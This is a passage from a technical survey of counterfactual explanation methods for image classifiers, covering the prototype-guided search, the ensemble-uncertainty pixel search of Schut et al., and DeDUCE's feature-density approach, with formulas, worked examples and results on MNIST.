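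They scaled the pixel values to run from −0.5 to 0.5 and set β to 0.1. The reset would therefore erase changes of 0.02 per pixel, like those that fooled the linear classifier in the earlier example.

The search runs for a fixed number of steps. It returns the image with the smallest distance penalty, β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², among those that changed the classifier's answer. This image may not have the lowest total loss. Seldon's software then repeats the search with a different c, lower if the last run succeeded and higher if it failed.

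A user who can only query a black-box classifier has to estimate its gradient numerically, by slightly raising and lowering each pixel's value and comparing the answers. For an MNIST image, this takes 2 × 784 = 1,568 predictions per step. The prototype term doesn't need these predictions, because the user has the encoder and can backpropagate through it. Van Looveren and Klaise therefore drop the prediction term for black boxes and query the classifier only once per step, to check whether its answer has changed. This made 100 steps about a hundred times faster.

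The prototype can replace the prediction term only if it pulls hard enough. Take the two-pixel image (0.3, 0.7) from the first section, whose class changes when the first pixel becomes brighter than the second. Let the prototype be (0.7, 0.3), let the code simply be the two pixels, and set β to 0.1. Without a prediction term, the prototype's pull and the distance penalties balance when each pixel has moved by

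(0.8θ − 0.1) / (2 + 2θ)

To change the answer, each pixel must move by more than 0.2. With θ = 1, each pixel moves only 0.175, so the answer stays the same. With θ = 2, the image settles at (0.55, 0.45), which is in the new class. The smallest θ that changes the answer is just above 1.25, but on real images nobody can calculate it in advance.

If no encoder is available, the method builds for each class a *k-d tree*, a data structure that finds near neighbours quickly by splitting the data along one coordinate at a time. The prototype is then a single training example, the k-th nearest in the closest other class, and the loss measures distance to it in the original input space. Van Looveren and Klaise tested this version on medical records with 30 numbers each. It suits images less well because two pictures of the same digit can differ in many pixels.

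### Is this vector quantisation?

Theobald and colleagues describe the method as a search "based on vectorial quantification", probably a literal translation of *quantification vectorielle*, the French term for vector quantisation. The description does not fit the method well, and they left out both the phrase and the citation in their 2024 version of *Clarity*.

Vector quantisation replaces a vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list, the *codebook*. *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the VQ-VAE, the best-known image model of this kind. Its encoder turns a 128 by 128 colour photograph into a 32 by 32 grid of vectors. The model replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 codebook entries, and the decoder rebuilds the photograph from those entries. Storing only the entries' index numbers takes about a fortieth of the space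 of the raw pixels.

Choosing the nearest codebook entry is a discrete step with no useful gradient, so during training van den Oord and colleagues copy the gradient from the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. A separate loss term moves each codebook entry towards the encoder outputs assigned to it.

A codebook entry thus ends up near the middle of a cluster of codes, much like a prototype, which is the average of K codes. *Generative Models* (2026) describes each entry as a summary of a cluster, and *Generating Diverse High-Fidelity Images with VQ-VAE-2* (2019) calls the entries "prototype vectors". Van Looveren and Klaise pick the nearest prototype, just as a VQ-VAE picks the nearest entry.

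A VQ-VAE differs in that it learns one codebook for all images, and the codebook's entries have no class labels. Van Looveren and Klaise compute new prototypes for each original image and never replace the image's code with one. The prototype only adds a term to the loss, and the image still changes by small gradient steps.

Prototypes, quantisation and counterfactuals do meet in an older type of classifier, *learning vector quantisation*, which stores several labelled prototypes and gives each input the label of the nearest one. *On the computation of counterfactual explanations* (2019) describes how to find counterfactuals for it. For each prototype p of the target class, the method finds the closest input to the original that is nearer to p than to any prototype of another class. It then keeps the best of these results. With ordinary straight-line distance, the condition is simple:

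‖x' − p‖² ≤ ‖x' − q‖² for every prototype q of another class

The squared terms in x' cancel, leaving only linear inequalities, which a standard solver can handle without gradient descent through a neural network. The counterfactual has to cross the midpoint between prototypes but need not go near p, so it can be as ambiguous as any other image on a class boundary.

*GCFX* (2026) uses a learned codebook directly to explain neural networks that classify graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. The codebook stores local patterns from the graphs. The method represents a graph by codebook entries and replaces them with others to obtain the code of a counterfactual. It is meant to explain the model's behaviour as a whole, whereas a visual counterfactual explains one decision. For images, Yang, Shi and colleagues, in *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative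 Models*, score codebook entries by how much they matter in a picture, but their method explains image generators, not classifiers.

### Results on MNIST

Van Looveren and Klaise compared six versions of their loss in 2019. They took 50 test digits from each class and ran three searches per digit, giving 1,500 counterfactuals per version. The classifier was a small convolutional network with 98.6 per cent accuracy. They set K to 5, and all six versions included the two distance terms.

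| Other terms in the loss | Mean gradient steps |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 5,158 |
| Prediction, autoencoder | 2,380 |
| Prediction, prototype | 835 |
| Prediction, autoencoder, prototype | 497 |
| Prototype | 777 |
| Autoencoder, prototype | 1,116 |

Adding the prototype to the plain loss cut the number of steps by 84 per cent and the time by 77 per cent. Part of this gain arose because most of the time with the plain loss was spent finding a workable c. If c was too small, the L1 penalty cancelled every change, and if it was too large, too many pixels changed. The step counts include this search for c but not any work that went into choosing θ.

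Adding a prototype also improved the images. In one example, the two versions without a prototype turned a 2 into something that still looked like a 2, while all four versions with a prototype produced a clear 0. The prototype versions also did better on IM1, Van Looveren and Klaise's own realism score. The plain loss made the smallest changes, as expected, because apart from the prediction term it only penalises the size of the change.

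The prototype also affected which classes the search reached. In a larger run, the version with the prediction and autoencoder terms turned 2,819 of 5,377 digits into 8s and only eight into 1s. With a prototype in place of the autoencoder term, 606 of 5,206 became 8s and 88 became 1s. When the target class isn't fixed, the search seems to end in whichever class is easiest to reach, and the prototype weakens this tendency. Few digits became 1s even with the prototype, and 1 was also the target in the failed pixel search by Theobald and colleagues.

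Van Looveren and Klaise used the images from this run to test statistically whether counterfactuals of each class resemble real digits of that class. In classes with more than 200 images, the two versions without a prototype mostly failed the test. When they pooled all the classes, however, the plain loss did well, because its images looked much like the originals, which are real digits, and the pooled test ignored the new labels. A realism measure that ignores the target class can therefore give adversarial examples a good score.

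These comparisons cover versions of a single loss on one easy image dataset. Van Looveren and Klaise did not test the method on photographs or against a latent search such as REVISE.

### The cost of so many weights

The simple pixel search has one weight, λ. The full prototype loss has four (c, β, γ and θ), and the user must also set κ and K. The terms interact, so a good value for one weight can depend on the others. In the table, adding the autoencoder term to a loss with a prototype cut the steps by 40 per cent when the prediction term was present and raised them by 44 per cent when it was absent. These changes may not be due to the autoencoder term alone, because Van Looveren and Klaise also halved θ from 200 to 100 whenever they used that term.

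Seldon advises users to plot the terms during the search to check that none dominates, and to test the weights on their own data. Its MNIST example sets both γ and θ to 100, while relax, another software library with a version of the method, sets both to 0.1. Neither choice is wrong, because the two libraries use different networks and prediction losses, but users can't assume the same values will work for their own models.

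On the medical records, Van Looveren and Klaise found that values of θ from 10 to 200 all worked well. The prototype term also makes some of the other terms unnecessary. On MNIST, the version with only the distance and prototype terms was the fastest of the six and had the best IM1 score, and it needs only β, θ and K.

In that simpler version, however, the classifier labels the sample and determines when its answer has changed, but its gradient no longer steers the image. Suppose two classifiers give the original and the sample the same labels, but one relies on the shape of a digit and the other on a stray mark. The search would follow the same path for both, and their counterfactuals could differ only in where along that path each classifier's answer changed.

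## Schut et al. change one pixel at a time under an ensemble

Schut et al. use only the cross-entropy as their loss and rely on the ensemble's uncertainty to keep the image realistic, so they need no autoencoder and no weights to balance different loss terms.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A classifier's prediction for an image can be uncertain for two reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from a lack of training data near the image. Many functions fit the training data equally well but give different predictions where there is no data. More data would reduce this uncertainty. *Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from ambiguity in the data itself. A digit with a half-closed loop could be a 4 or a 9, and more training images would not settle which.

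Schut and colleagues want a counterfactual to be both realistic and unambiguous. They use low epistemic uncertainty as a proxy for realism and low aleatoric uncertainty as a proxy for lack of ambiguity. Earlier methods aimed mostly for realism.

The argument for the link to realism starts from Bayes' rule. An image is realistic for the target class if it is likely among images of that class, and

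p(x' | y') ∝ p(y' | x') · p(x')

The classifier's output estimates the first factor on the right. The second factor is the likelihood of the image among training images of all classes, and estimating it normally requires a generative model. Schut et al. use epistemic uncertainty instead, because it should be low near the training data and rise with distance from it. This roughly ranks images by likelihood but doesn't give their probabilities.

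Researchers still argue about whether the two categories are adequate. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford-Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) find that existing discussions of them are incoherent and that two categories cannot express all the quantities researchers care about. There is still a standard way to compute both kinds of uncertainty for an ensemble.

### Predictive entropy

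The ensemble's prediction is the average of its M members' probabilities:

p̄(y | x') = (1/M) · Σm pm(y | x')

*Predictive entropy* measures how widely this average is spread over the classes:

h(x') = −Σy p̄(y | x') · log p̄(y | x')

The entropy of the ensemble's prediction is zero when one class has all the probability, and highest when every class has the same share. *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) gives the usual way to split this entropy into two parts. One is the members' own uncertainty, measured by their average entropy. The other is their disagreement, measured by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between each member's prediction and the ensemble's. Researchers usually read the first as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

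Suppose four networks have to decide between 4 and 9. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Members' probabilities for 4 | Average | Predictive entropy | Own uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |

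In the first three rows, every member is equally sure of its own answer, but the entropy more than triples as the members come to disagree. The last two rows have the same entropy, but in one the members split into two confident groups that disagree, which suggests a strange image, and in the other all four members are undecided, which suggests an ambiguous one. Predictive entropy doesn't distinguish these cases, but a search meant to avoid both can minimise it.

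### Proposition 1

Schut and colleagues begin with an objective like the one from Wachter and colleagues, but with predictive entropy in place of the distance:

minimise over x', maximise over λ: λ · loss(f(x'), y') + h(x')

They state in Proposition 1 that any image that minimises the cross-entropy loss also minimises predictive entropy. The loss reaches its minimum, zero, only when the target class has probability 1 and every other class has probability 0. That prediction also has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. They conclude that the entropy term is redundant and drop it, along with λ and the search for its value.

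The proposition holds only at that minimum, which a real search never reaches. A softmax output gives every class a probability above zero, as the proof assumes, so the target's probability is always below 1. Away from the minimum, cross-entropy and entropy can move in opposite directions. With two classes, raising the target's probability from 0.10 to 0.50 lowers the cross-entropy from 2.30 to 0.69 but raises the entropy from 0.33 to 0.69. Entropy also doesn't depend on which class has the highest probability. If the ensemble assigns the original image a probability near 1 of being a 9, the entropy is already low before the search begins.

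The shortcut works in practice because the search continues until the average target probability reaches 0.99. With ten classes, the entropy is then at most 0.08, against a maximum of 2.30. Disagreement is one part of the entropy, so it cannot exceed 0.08 either.

The rule also constrains each network individually. Schut et al. use 50 networks on MNIST, so for the average to reach 0.99, their target probabilities must sum to at least 49.5. The other 49 networks can contribute at most 49, so the search continues while any network's target probability is below 0.5.

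### Do the members disagree about unrealistic images?

Proposition 1 also holds for a single network, which can be very confident about an adversarial example. The realism therefore has to come from the ensemble members disagreeing about unrealistic images, and the proposition does not prove that they do.

In *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*, Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) ran the search on one ordinary MNIST network, with no ensemble and no adversarial training, to turn a 9 into a 7. The network gave the result a very high probability of being a 7, but the image looked like an adversarial example. The test didn't meet the conditions Schut and colleagues designed the method for, so it is evidence that those conditions matter, not that the method fails when they hold.

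Schut and colleagues ran two checks. First, they mixed pictures of clothes into the MNIST test images and found that ensembles of 5 to 50 networks were more accurate than a single network at a given level of confidence. Second, they compared real medical records with random numbers. The predictive entropy of 50 adversarially trained networks clearly separated the two, while that of a single network did not. Because the second check changed both the number of networks and the training, it does not show how much the ensemble contributed.

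*Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) warns that five models might agree by chance far from the training data. Adding members reduces that risk, but making each member larger may not help. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each member was itself an ensemble. As these sub-ensembles grew, they disagreed less with one another and became worse at detecting images from a different dataset. Disagreement also shrank in wider single networks, even fairly small ones trained on MNIST. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports a similar collapse in ensembles of graph neural networks, whose members kept agreeing on shifted data even as their errors grew.

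A counterfactual search is also a harder test than any of these, because nobody chose the random numbers or pictures of clothes to satisfy the ensemble. The search looks for an image that every member accepts, so it could find one of the few unrealistic images on which they agree.

### The algorithm

Schut and colleagues adapted the *Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (JSMA), a method for making adversarial examples that changes one influential pixel at a time. Their version runs as follows:

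1. Copy the original image and set a counter to zero for each pixel.
2. Compute the gradient of each network's cross-entropy loss with respect to the pixels, and average the gradients: S = (1/M) · Σm ∇x' loss(fm(x'), y').
3. Among the pixels that have changed fewer than n times, pick the pixel i with the largest absolute value of S.
4. Move that pixel a fixed amount against the gradient: x'i ← x'i − δ · sign(Si).
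5. Clip the pixel to the range from 0 to 1 and add one to its counter.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until the average target probability reaches the threshold or the steps run out.

Step 4 of the printed pseudocode adds the sign of the gradient, which would raise the loss. The slip may come from JSMA, where adding is correct because the method uses derivatives of the network's outputs instead of a loss.

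On MNIST, δ is 0.2 and n is 5, so a pixel can go from black to white in exactly five changes. The limit of 3,920 steps is five for each of the 784 pixels. The method changes one pixel at a time as a rough way to keep the L0 distance small, instead of including a distance term in the loss. Users can also lock inputs that must not change, such as a house's location when the model predicts its price.

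Averaging the gradients makes the search concentrate on the networks that still give the target a low probability. If a network gives the target probability p, the gradient with respect to its target score has size 1 − p. In the second row of the table, with 4 as the target, this is 0.95 for the dissenting network and 0.05 for each of the others. The dissenting network's gradient is therefore 19 times as large at the score, although its effect on the pixels also depends on how sensitive the score is to them.

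### Measuring realism with IM1 and IM2

To score realism, Schut and colleagues use Van Looveren and Klaise's IM1. It needs one autoencoder trained only on the target class, AEy', and another trained only on the original class, AEy:

IM1 = ‖x' − AEy'(x')‖₂² / ( ‖x' − AEy(x')‖₂² + ε )

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Lower values are better. When a 9 is changed into a 4, for example, a value below 1 means that the autoencoder for 4s reproduces the new image better than the autoencoder for 9s does. Schut and colleagues say the autoencoder in the denominator was trained on all classes, but their formula uses the one trained on the original class.

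Van Looveren and Klaise also proposed IM2, which compares the target-class autoencoder with one trained on every class, AE:

IM2 = ‖AEy'(x') − AE(x')‖₂² / ( ‖x'‖₁ + ε )

Schut and colleagues tested IM1 and IM2 on real MNIST digits of the target class, which are ideal counterfactuals, and on random images from EMNIST, a related collection of handwritten characters. IM1 differed significantly between the two groups but IM2 did not, so they rejected IM2. A likely weakness of IM2 is that it compares two reconstructions with each other but not with the image itself, so a strange image gets a good score if both autoencoders distort it in the same way.

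IM1 passed this check, but it is still an incomplete measure of realism. The check used whole characters from another dataset, not digits with adversarial noise. IM1 is also a ratio of two errors, so it can look good even when both errors are large.

### Results on MNIST

Schut and colleagues generated counterfactuals for 100 test digits and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. The table gives the averages, with standard deviations across the seeds in brackets.

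| Method | IM1 | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Schut and colleagues | 0.98 (0.02) | 38.3 (3.5) |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 1.12 (0.06) | 47.7 (4.9) |
| JSMA | 1.11 (0.01) | 14.4 (2.3) |

The new method had the best realism score, and its changes were smaller than those of the prototype method. JSMA made the smallest changes, as expected of an adversarial attack. The comparison with JSMA is more informative because both methods edit pixels one by one, and the new method's larger changes evidently made its counterfactuals somewhat more realistic. Even so, its score of 0.98 is only just below 1. If the denominator is the one in the formula, the autoencoder for the original class reproduced the typical counterfactual almost as well as the one for the target class.

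The comparison with the prototype method is less even. Van Looveren and Klaise normally let the search move to the nearest class, but here it had to reach a randomly chosen class, which is harder. Schut and colleagues think this is probably why the prototype images looked less realistic than in the original paper. They also tuned their own method's settings on the training images, but took the prototype method's settings from its paper and software.

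Schut et al. made the task easier for every method by leaving out difficult pairs of digits, such as turning a 6 into a 2. The averages are therefore little evidence of how the methods perform on the hardest cases. Theobald and colleagues later reported that Schut et al.'s method fails on some digit pairs.

The gap in IM1 was much larger on two tabular datasets. On breast-cancer records, the new method scored 0.89 and the prototype method 2.81, but the new method's changes were about twice as large. Van Looveren and Klaise had reported a far better score for their prototype method on these records, close to 0.89, but Schut and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after matching the original number of test cases.

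Realism on MNIST improved as the ensemble grew to about ten networks and then levelled off, so most of the 50 networks in the main experiment probably added little. Adversarial training improved IM1 further but made the changes less sparse. For this training, Schut and colleagues added images altered by the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.15, which is enough to fool an ordinary network about 90 per cent of the time.

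Adversarial training tends to improve the uncertainty estimates, and it also makes a network's gradients follow the visible shape of the digit more closely. Both effects can help, but the second does not depend on uncertainty, so the good scores are not purely evidence for the theory that low uncertainty produces realism.

Schut et al.'s method had mixed results in an independent benchmark by Altmeyer and colleagues, who measured how much counterfactuals differ in structure from real images of the target class (lower is better). On a small convolutional network, the method averaged 0.289, compared with 0.301 for REVISE and 0.335 for the plain pixel search. On a simpler network, where the 9 had turned into an unconvincing 7, it still scored 0.303, almost level with REVISE. Evidently, a method can average well on this measure and still produce images that look adversarial. In another example,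 Altmeyer and colleagues used five methods to try to turn a 3 into a 5, and only Schut et al.'s failed to change the classifier's answer.

### Jagged strokes, many networks and small images

The counterfactual digits have rougher strokes than real ones because the algorithm changes single pixels and nothing in it rewards smooth lines. Schut and colleagues accept this because the images still show the main change, which may be enough for an explanation. For example, an extra stroke turns a 4 into a 9. In Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the algorithm turned a dress into trousers by adding a split, and a pullover into a coat by adding a zip.

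Training and running the ensemble takes a lot of computation. The average L1 distance is 38.3 and each step changes a pixel by at most 0.2, so a digit needs at least 190 steps on average. With 50 networks, that comes to about 9,500 gradient computations. Schut and colleagues respond that applications that require explanations for users will often need uncertainty estimates anyway. They also suggest ways to estimate uncertainty with less computation, such as Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with different units randomly switched off.

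Larger images are a more serious problem. A 256 by 256 colour photograph has about 250 times as many numbers as an MNIST digit, so changing the same share of them would take nearly 50,000 steps. Schut and colleagues tested images no larger than 28 by 28 pixels.

### Giving each uncertainty its own term

Altmeyer and colleagues later brought back the explicit uncertainty term that Proposition 1 had removed, in a form that works without an ensemble. They use *conformal prediction*, which calibrates on images held back from training and then turns a classifier's output into a set of plausible labels. The set is larger when the classifier is uncertain about an input, so their loss penalises its size. Their full method also penalises images that are atypical of the target class according to the classifier's own scores.

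In 2025, researchers went further and based the whole search on the two uncertainties. The loss rewards a higher target probability and penalises epistemic uncertainty from the start, then adds a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty once the target probability passes 0.5. This order makes sense because a path from one class to another usually has to cross an ambiguous region, but it doesn't have to leave the data. The search also measures uncertainty at random points around the current input, so it favours the middle of a well-understood region over its edge.

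This gives more control than a single entropy score but brings back weights that the user has to tune. Low uncertainty alone did not keep the results close to the originals, and adding a distance penalty worked better overall. The experiments covered nine tabular datasets and no images.

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, instead use the uncertainty of the original input to decide whether to explain it. If the epistemic uncertainty is high, they reject the explanation, because the model has learned too little about that kind of input. If only the aleatoric uncertainty is high, they offer a counterfactual, since another class is probably close by. Their counterfactual is the nearest training example with a different label. This guarantees realism without any search, but it may change the image much more than is needed to change the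 classifier's answer.

All the methods that separate the two uncertainties need a classifier that estimates both well. In the 2025 search experiments, the members of an ordinary ensemble disagreed so little that epistemic uncertainty was mostly close to zero, and penalising it made almost no difference. An ensemble trained to keep its members diverse gave the search more epistemic uncertainty to penalise.

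## Höltgen et al. replace the ensemble with a density over features

Many people who want to debug an image classifier have one large network, with no ensemble or generative model. Höltgen and colleagues, including Schut, designed DeDUCE (Deep Deterministic Uncertainty-based Counterfactual Explanations) for this case. Like the method of Schut et al., DeDUCE changes one pixel at a time and treats low epistemic uncertainty as a sign of realism, but it estimates that uncertainty from a single network.

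The network's own confidence is not a good enough estimate. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) points out that networks trained on the same data can differ widely in their confidence about the same unfamiliar image. An ensemble uses these differences to measure uncertainty, but a single network has no other predictions to compare with its own. The paper's method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), instead checks how closely the network's *features*, the activations in its last convolutional layer, resemble those of training images.

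### Why the network needs special training

This check fails if the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones, a problem called *feature collapse*. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (Jimenez and Katzfuss, 2025) illustrates this with a network trained only on cats and dogs. By its last layers, the network may have discarded whatever distinguishes a mouse from a cat, so a mouse gets the same features as a familiar cat.

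The features therefore need to be *sensitive*, which means that different images get different features. They also need to be *smooth*, so that a small change to the image moves them only a little. Without smoothness, faint noise could carry an image's features into the middle of another class. If h(x) is the list of features for image x, the two requirements are

a · ‖x1 − x2‖ ≤ ‖h(x1) − h(x2)‖ ≤ b · ‖x1 − x2‖

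with a above zero for sensitivity and b not too large for smoothness.

A *residual network*, or ResNet, makes both bounds easier to obtain. Each of its blocks adds a correction g(x) to its input x, so the output is x + g(x). If the corrections for any two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs, the block's outputs are between 1 − α and 1 + α times as far apart as its inputs. With α = 0.5, for example, the outputs are between 0.5 and 1.5 times as far apart.

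*Spectral normalisation* keeps α small by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix. This norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. After each training step, the procedure estimates the norm and, if it exceeds a limit c, shrinks the weights until it equals c. For example, if the norm is 4 and c is 0.8, the procedure multiplies the weights by 0.2.

*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the bounds for a whole network of m blocks as a = (1 − α)^m and b = (1 + α)^m. These bounds are loose. With ten blocks and α = 0.5, the features of two images could be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times as far apart as the images themselves.

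Höltgen and colleagues state that a limit of c ≤ 1 is enough to enforce both properties, but at α = 1 the lower bound is zero and no longer guarantees sensitivity. Other parts of the network, such as batch normalisation, also rescale distances, so researchers tune c by experiment. Mukhoti and colleagues chose c = 3 for their digit experiments, well outside the range the theorem covers. The support for spectral normalisation is therefore mainly empirical.

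### A Gaussian for each class

Once the network is trained, DDU passes the training images through it once and computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in each class. These define one Gaussian distribution per class. For a class t and features z, the log density is

log pt(z) = −½ · (z − μt)ᵀ Σt⁻¹ (z − μt) + constant

The density is highest at the class mean and falls as the features move away from it. Because of the covariance, it falls faster in directions where the class's training images hardly differ. DDU adds the densities of all the classes, weighted by how common each class is, and treats a low total as high epistemic uncertainty.

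Mukhoti and colleagues tested this on digits and pictures of clothes. The density from a spectrally normalised ResNet separated the two, while two networks without residual connections or spectral normalisation gave them overlapping densities. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and tried to detect photographs of house numbers. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a familiar image above an unfamiliar one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. DDU scored 97.9 per cent, about the same as an ensemble of five networks at 97.7. Without spectral normalisation, the density still scored 96.1, so most of the performance in this test did not depend on it.

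### The search direction

DeDUCE aims to lower the cross-entropy loss ℓ, so that the classifier chooses the target class, and to raise the density of the image's features under the target class's Gaussian.

The method ignores the other classes' densities because the original image is usually near the middle of its own class, so raising the total density could keep it there. Höltgen and colleagues warn that including the original class could make the search unstable.

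The density term resembles the prototype term of Van Looveren and Klaise. If a class varied equally in every direction, raising its log density would mean reducing the squared distance to the class mean. The class mean is a prototype averaged over the whole class. But DeDUCE measures this distance in the classifier's own features, so it needs no separate encoder.

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to minimise λ · ℓ − log pt(h(x')). But the two terms can differ greatly in scale, and the user would have to find a suitable λ. DeDUCE instead divides each gradient by the current size of its term:

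g = ∇ℓ / ℓ − ∇log pt / |log pt|

The gradients are with respect to the pixels. A pixel now scores highly if changing it makes a large *relative* difference to either term.

Suppose the loss is 2 and the log density is −400. Brightening pixel A lowers the loss at a rate of 0.2 and raises the log density at a rate of 4. Brightening pixel B changes them at rates of 0.02 and 20. With λ = 1, A scores 4.2 and B scores 20.02, so the search changes B, almost entirely because of the density. After rescaling, A scores 0.2/2 + 4/400 = 0.11 and B scores 0.02/2 + 20/400 = 0.06, so the search changes A.

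Multiplying g by |log pt| does not change the order of the pixels, and it gives the gradient of the simple objective with λ = |log pt| / ℓ. In the example, λ is 200. Apart from momentum, DeDUCE is thus equivalent to a search that recomputes λ at every step. The absolute value of the log density is necessary because a density can be above or below 1, so its logarithm can be positive or negative. The logarithm can also be close to zero, in which case dividing by it makes the density term very large, and the loss has almost no effect on which pixel changes in that step.

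DeDUCE also uses *momentum*, a technique from work on adversarial attacks. Each new g includes 0.6 times the previous one, so a pixel that scores highly for several steps in a row has an advantage over one that does so only once. Momentum changed only about 1.3 per cent of the counterfactuals, so the method would work nearly as well without it.

### The loop and the 50 per cent rule

With the Gaussians already fitted, DeDUCE runs the same loop as Schut et al., but uses g in place of the ensemble's averaged gradient. Each step picks the pixel i with the largest absolute value of g, among those still below their limit of changes, and moves it a fixed amount against the gradient:

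x'i ← x'i − δ · sign(gi)

The search ends when the target probability exceeds 0.5 or after 700 steps. The printed pseudocode adds the sign instead of subtracting it, the same error as in the paper by Schut et al.

A threshold of 0.5 suits debugging, where the aim is to find the smallest change that makes the classifier give the right answer. In one example, DeDUCE turned a 4 into a 9 by changing only three pixels. Schut et al. use a threshold of 0.99 because they also want an unambiguous image, whereas DeDUCE's images are ambiguous to the classifier by design, even when they look realistic.

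Schut et al.'s threshold also limits how much the ensemble can disagree, whereas DeDUCE's rule depends only on the target probability. The density influences which pixels change, but the search can stop while the image's density is still low.

Distances measured under the two rules are not comparable either. DeDUCE's average L1 distance on MNIST was about 12, against 38 for Schut et al., but part of that gap must come from DeDUCE stopping earlier. The search introduced in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which starts to penalise aleatoric uncertainty at 0.5, is a compromise between the two rules. The paper attributes more robust counterfactuals to this second phase.

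### How much the rescaling helps

Höltgen and colleagues compared the rescaled direction with a range of fixed weights on MNIST. A larger λ gives the classification loss more influence, and λ = 0 leaves only the density.

| Search direction | Pixels changed | L1 distance |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 27.36 | 13.47 |
| λ = 1 | 27.29 | 13.45 |
| λ = 100 | 25.88 | 12.92 |
| λ = 1,000 | 24.58 | 12.38 |
| λ = 10,000 | 25.10 | 12.53 |
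| λ = 100,000 | 25.38 | 12.65 |
| Rescaled terms | 24.47 | 12.32 |

Rescaling gave the best result, but λ = 1,000 was only a tenth of a pixel behind. That difference matters little, because DeDUCE's average varied by about half a pixel between sets of test images in the main experiment. The practical benefit of rescaling is that users don't have to search for λ, but this benefit is modest because every weight from 1,000 to 100,000 came within one pixel of the best result.

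The density alone changed the classifier's answer in 99.9 per cent of cases, using about three more pixels. This makes sense because the classifier's output depends on the same features that the density term moves towards the target class.

The ablation reports only distances and failure rates, so it does not show whether the density term makes the images more realistic, which is the term's main purpose. At λ = 100,000, where the density probably has little influence, the search changed only about one pixel more than the full method. The paper's main benchmark compares DeDUCE with JSMA, the adversarial attack that both pixel-by-pixel methods adapt. But JSMA was run on networks without spectral normalisation, so any difference in realism could come from the training as well as from the density.

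Höltgen and colleagues judged the images by eye and with an automatic realism score, and they acknowledge that a human study is still needed. DeDUCE had the most trouble producing 0s and 1s.

### Beyond MNIST

The method needs a spectrally normalised ResNet, which seriously limits its use for debugging. A company with an ordinary classifier would have to retrain it first, and the counterfactuals would then explain the new network, which may not make the same mistakes.

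Jimenez and Katzfuss suggest avoiding retraining by fitting the density to an earlier layer of the existing network, before its features have collapsed. They discard layers where variation within classes makes up less than 20 per cent of the total variation in the features. From the rest they take the layer whose class averages best predict the labels. With this change, VGG-16, an ordinary network without residual connections, detected unfamiliar images as well as a spectrally normalised ResNet-18. A counterfactual search is more demanding than this detection task, however, because it actively looks for images with a high density.

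Höltgen and colleagues presented DeDUCE at a workshop in 2021 under the title "Generating Counterfactual Explanations At Scale", but they tested it only on MNIST. Each step needs the gradients of one network instead of an ensemble of 50, but the number of steps still grows with image size. Changing the same share of a 256 by 256 colour photograph would take at least 6,000 steps at one value per step, although the algorithm can change several values at once.

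The density may also be less reliable on photographs. Mukhoti and colleagues tested DDU on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside ImageNet's usual classes, chosen to fool classifiers. Their two residual networks scored only 59 and 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. This beat ensembles of three networks, but it suggests that many unrealistic images could also receive a high density. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2021) found that single-network methods of this kind scale to realistic vision tasks but give poorly calibrated uncertainty when the data gradually change. Poor calibration alone may do DeDUCE little harm, since the search depends on which changes raise the density, not on its exact value.

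No published work appears to test DeDUCE on larger images. The closest follow-up is *Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (2023), in which Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry change unfamiliar inputs until they resemble the training data. They split the features into those that help distinguish the classes and those that don't, then raise the density of each group in turn. On all five of their tabular datasets, this needed smaller changes than raising a single density over all the features, as DeDUCE does. On diabetes records, the average L1 distance was 3.9 instead of 7.5. They did not run DeDUCE or test any images.

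Other researchers have combined similar densities with a generative model. *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space* (2023) describes a latent space trained so that each class forms a Gaussian. The search then only involves moving the image's code in a straight line towards the target class's mean. *Enhancing Counterfactual Image Generation Using Mahalanobis Distance with Distribution Preferences* (2024) describes a search in feature space that uses a GAN to produce the image. Both papers report results on MNIST, and both methods use a generator, which DeDUCE was designed to avoid.

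## Boreiko et al. search inside an l_p ball

A user who sets a distance penalty λ finds out how far the image has moved only when the search ends. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, fix the maximum distance in advance:

maximise over x': log p(y' | x') subject to: ‖x' − x‖p ≤ ε and every pixel value between 0 and 1

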